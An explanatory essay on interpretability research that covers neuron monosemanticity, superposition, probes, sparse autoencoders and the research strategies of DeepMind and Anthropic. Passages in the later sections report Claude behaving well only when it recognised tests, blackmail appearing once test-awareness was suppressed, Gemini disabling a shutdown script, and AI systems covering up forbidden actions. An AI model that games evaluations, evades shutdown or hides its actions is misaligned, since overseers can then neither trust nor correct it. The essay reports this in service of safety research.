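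Cammarata's evidence starts with the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things.

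His figures for language models are rougher. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. He attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. One neuron responded to texts about the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, but in those cases it was often detecting that "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it only looked at the preceding text. Other neurons had developed in stages. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

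Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. The second choice matters a lot because Olah looks for traces of superposition in the weak activations.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata as a co-author, tested how much the weak activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

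- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The team switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired.
- From the descriptions, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

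The comparison with random text is lenient, since even a vague description would often pass. The other two tests are harder, and passing them is good evidence that the descriptions capture what strong activations do. The rise in loss is less conclusive because it is an average, which could hide damage to rare features, the ones a network could most easily store in superposition. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

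inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. As models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. None of this tests whether a given neuron makes sense, so Cammarata's 90% could still be right. But nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, however clean each one is.

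Cammarata and Tigges work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Goodfire has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Results from outside Goodfire are therefore especially useful. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

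More support came from Anthropic's Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about password cracking and for a question about the Gospels, which makes it look polysemantic. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", as in the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is not the share of polysemantic neurons, because it doesn't count a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

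Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two camps in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). A language model passes a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and neurons read from it and add their results to it. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models near their full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components than there are neurons.

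Her view is consistent with much of the evidence from both sides. Olah's argument about sushi and pizza concerns word embeddings, which a language model puts into the residual stream first, and his colleagues' dictionary of 34 million features also came from the stream. Cammarata's figures concern the neurons. In *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Chan had warned in 2024 against confusing superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, with the question of whether single neurons are easy to describe.

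If the stream is compressed, the connections between clean neurons can still be hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that neurons are polysemantic, but the problem they study arises in the stream. When many features have to pass through a few dimensions, two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, which someone reading the weights would take for part of a circuit. To find out whether it is, researchers have to check whether the two features are ever active together and how removing the connection affects the loss.

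## When to start from a hypothesis or a practical problem

Cataloguing a network's features and then checking the catalogue can take months. Researchers who already know which concept they care about can often skip both steps. For example, someone who wants to detect requests for help with a crime can train a probe on labelled requests without listing everything else the model represents.

### When the concept is already known

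A probe turns a layer's activations x into a probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w · x + c)

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and c until p matches the labels. This fits the direction w to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions to reconstruct the activations, so it may not learn one that matches the concept a researcher has in mind. Researchers can also train a probe on the autoencoder's features instead of x. But the autoencoder computes those features from x, so they can't contain any information about the concept that x lacks, and they may be missing some that x has.

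Features could still have made a better detector if they generalised better to unfamiliar text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected this, reasoning that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be more robust. In March 2025 the team reported a test on prompts with harmful intent. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. The best single feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), a later account of the team's work, concludes that the prediction was mostly false. It reports similarly poor results from using autoencoders to make models unlearn things.

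In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose individual neurons in open models. The selection was based on the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful to someone who knows what concept they want to detect but has no labelled data.

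Labelled contrasts can also help change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts as a direction for awareness of being tested. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the model's activations partly suppressed the awareness, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues point out that features from sparse autoencoders did not beat this much simpler method.

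A researcher who can name a concept can still choose the wrong direction for it, though. Several other directions stopped Claude from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't lead to the blackmail that Lindsey's team saw with the successful direction. A researcher who measured only what Claude said about tests would have counted them all as successes.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

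In the 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that the distinction in the title reconciles results that seemed to conflict. The results are disappointing when the researcher names the concept first, as in detecting harmful intent, and encouraging when the task is to find unknown concepts. As in Olah's PHP example, a probe tests only for what someone has already labelled, but researchers can use an autoencoder to find new concepts to label.

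A project supervised by DeepMind researchers shows how the two methods fit together. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using autoencoders to study why language models make things up. They came across features that seemed to be active only when a model knew facts about the person or thing in the prompt, and others that seemed to be active only when it didn't. Changing these features made models invent answers where they would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Once researchers know that a model represents this distinction, they can train a probe on examples of familiar and unfamiliar names, so the autoencoder's poor record as a detector matters much less.

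This is a good argument for looking without a target, but a weaker one for sparse autoencoders, because other methods can also find unexpected things. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses ordinary language in place of a dictionary of directions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

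A practical problem can also narrow the search. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes earlier work that compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) had made it misbehave. The researchers began with the features whose activations had changed most. Shone and Dunlap similarly compared the neurons of original and fine-tuned models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in. Both teams started with a change they wanted to explain and didn't have to guess which concept had changed.

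### When a safety result is needed soon

DeepMind's team has gone further and now starts most of its research from practical problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, Nanda and colleagues explain that they no longer aim to reverse engineer networks completely, because they had found progress disappointing, both in their own work and in other people's. Autoencoders still reconstruct activations with a significant error, which shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component of a network, others can compensate, which makes the effect of the intervention hard to interpret. Current models also act over many steps and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than one pass through the network.

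Nanda and colleagues now start with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, such as detecting hidden aims in future models. They then pick a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. For hidden aims, one group of researchers can train an aim into a model while another group, which doesn't know the aim, tries to find it. Nanda and colleagues ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they choose another task.

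They adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured how well an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and found designs that scored better. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what reducing it would make possible. They say they learned far more from tasks such as the test on harmful prompts.

The team also tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they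 did not need to examine its activations.

Proxy tasks also have risks. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie. A more serious difficulty is that choosing a task means deciding what matters before looking, and Olah said in 2021 that he was not confident he knew what the safety problem was. The shutdown experiment partly eases this concern, since a team that started with a problem still found an explanation it might not have expected. But a team can only make such discoveries about problems it has already noticed.

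Nanda and colleagues therefore leave room for exploration. They recommend starting with a setting where interesting behaviour is likely, such as a capable model that has deceived someone, and setting a time limit in advance. They themselves aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the end, researchers should look for a way to test their findings, even if it is only a prediction about an intervention. The test should use a measure from outside interpretability. For example, showing that a direction derived from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature has a plausible label and some effect.

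Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they made Claude think it was in ordinary use. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character a chatbot plays. Its researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent this character. They needed that direction before they could ask whether holding the model to it would make the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early. Nanda and colleagues accept that this style suits Lindsey's team because it has good judgment and early access to new models, but they doubt that most readers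 have the same advantages.

Anthropic's priorities have since moved closer to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is partly because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

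Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes weaken the method that worked so well on Gemini's resistance to shutdown. If written reasoning reveals less, researchers have to look at activations more often, and they may not know beforehand which concepts to test for.

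Neither change of priorities refutes Olah's advice. Complete reverse engineering might arrive too late for those who need results within a few years, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Slow progress is evidence that the work is hard, but Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. They still count unexpected discoveries, including Claude's planning of rhymes, among interpretability's successes. Lindsey's team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Both groups have given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal, but the saying about gradient descent doesn't depend on that goal.

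### When the parts may not explain the whole

A harsher criticism is that the bottom-up approach works at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. In such complex systems, vast numbers of components interact weakly, and important properties appear only in the whole. Scientists usually start by studying their large-scale patterns.

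Their most interesting argument is that any explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to understand must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, a far smaller program could presumably do the same job. What the explanation leaves out will tend to be the unusual cases, where a safety failure is most likely.

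This counts against a short explanation of an entire model, but one behaviour may still have a short explanation, because most of those terabytes may have nothing to do with it. A few sentences can describe Claude's method for adding 36 and 59, but not the whole model. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

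Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop the method, and the article reports that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. But reducing honesty to a single pattern discards a lot of detail, so the method could miss unusual cases as easily as a circuit could. Researchers also have to name the property first, so the method has the same limits as a probe when the important concept is one nobody has thought of.

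The article also goes too far in calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for tracing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, later helped researchers design better alternatives to the standard language model. These examples show that studying a network's insides can be useful, but not that a complete description of its parts would be worth the effort.

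Olah agrees that the field needs to study larger structures. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared current work to microbiology and said he wanted something more like anatomy, with counterparts to organs. He said superposition is a large part of why researchers can't start with those larger structures. If each neuron takes part in many unrelated features, a map of which neurons work together will mix up the structures it is supposed to reveal. Researchers have to separate the features before they can see how those features form larger groups. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had already described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's later aims.

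The history of biology doesn't support this order of work, since anatomists described the heart long before anyone had seen a cell. They could because an organ has a visible boundary. Nobody knows whether the large structures in a network have anything similar, though some may. Lindsey's colleagues found the direction for the Assistant without first separating small features. They looked for the pattern that accounted for the most variation in a set of activations. Olah's answer also depends on superposition. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already clean, researchers could start looking for larger groups of them now.

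Researchers need not choose between the two levels. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook share the worry that dividing a system into pieces fails to show how the whole works. But they propose mechanistic interpretability as the remedy, by which they mean using the coordinated strategies of the life sciences to find out how a system is organised. Biologists move between organs, tissues and cells, and use what they learn at one level to decide what to look for at another.

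### When nobody can say what a part is

Working from the parts upwards assumes that researchers can recognise a part. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training as organisms compete under natural selection, with gradient descent keeping some circuits and eliminating others. But the theory's predictions depend on exactly how a circuit and its environment are defined, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. The essay concludes that what looked like details to fill in later were "the deep source of confusion".

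A researcher could describe InceptionV1's mirrored pathways for dogs' heads as one circuit or as two circuits with a shared ending. The choice hardly matters for a simple description of the network, but it matters for a theory of selection, which has to account for whether training could keep one pathway and discard the other. Recording more activations won't settle which definition to use. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests starting from the idea that the parts of a circuit survive or disappear together, then looking for groups of components that training selects as a unit.

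Even this theory has to start from observations. A companion to the essay lists facts about deep learning that any good account should explain, and researchers found many such facts before they had a theory. The case for starting with theory is therefore strongest for the limited task of defining the units before anyone claims to have counted them all.

Another way to put theory first is to train models on generated text, so that the researcher knows all the facts in it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li do this in the series *Physics of Language Models*, which takes the kind of physics approach that Batson contrasted with his own biological approach. For one experiment, they wrote biographies of invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers. After training a model on the biographies, they taught it to answer questions about some of the people and tested it on the others.

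When each person had only one biography, the model could memorise the text but still answer almost no questions about it. When the same facts appeared in several wordings and orders, it could answer most of them. Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to find where the model stored the facts. With varied biographies, a probe could read a fact from the activations at the person's name. Without the variation, the information was spread over other words in the biography, so a question that gave only the name would not retrieve it.

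This would be very hard to learn by observing a commercial model, because nobody knows exactly how often, or in how many wordings, each fact appeared in its training data. Here the researchers controlled both, so they could show that variation in the text made the difference. They also had perfect labels for their probes. However, the model and its world are artificial. Nanda and colleagues hold work on small or specially constructed models to a higher standard for this reason, since it can explain quirks that larger models don't share. But researchers can test the biography result on other models, which should also be worse at answering questions about facts that their training data repeated in only one wording.
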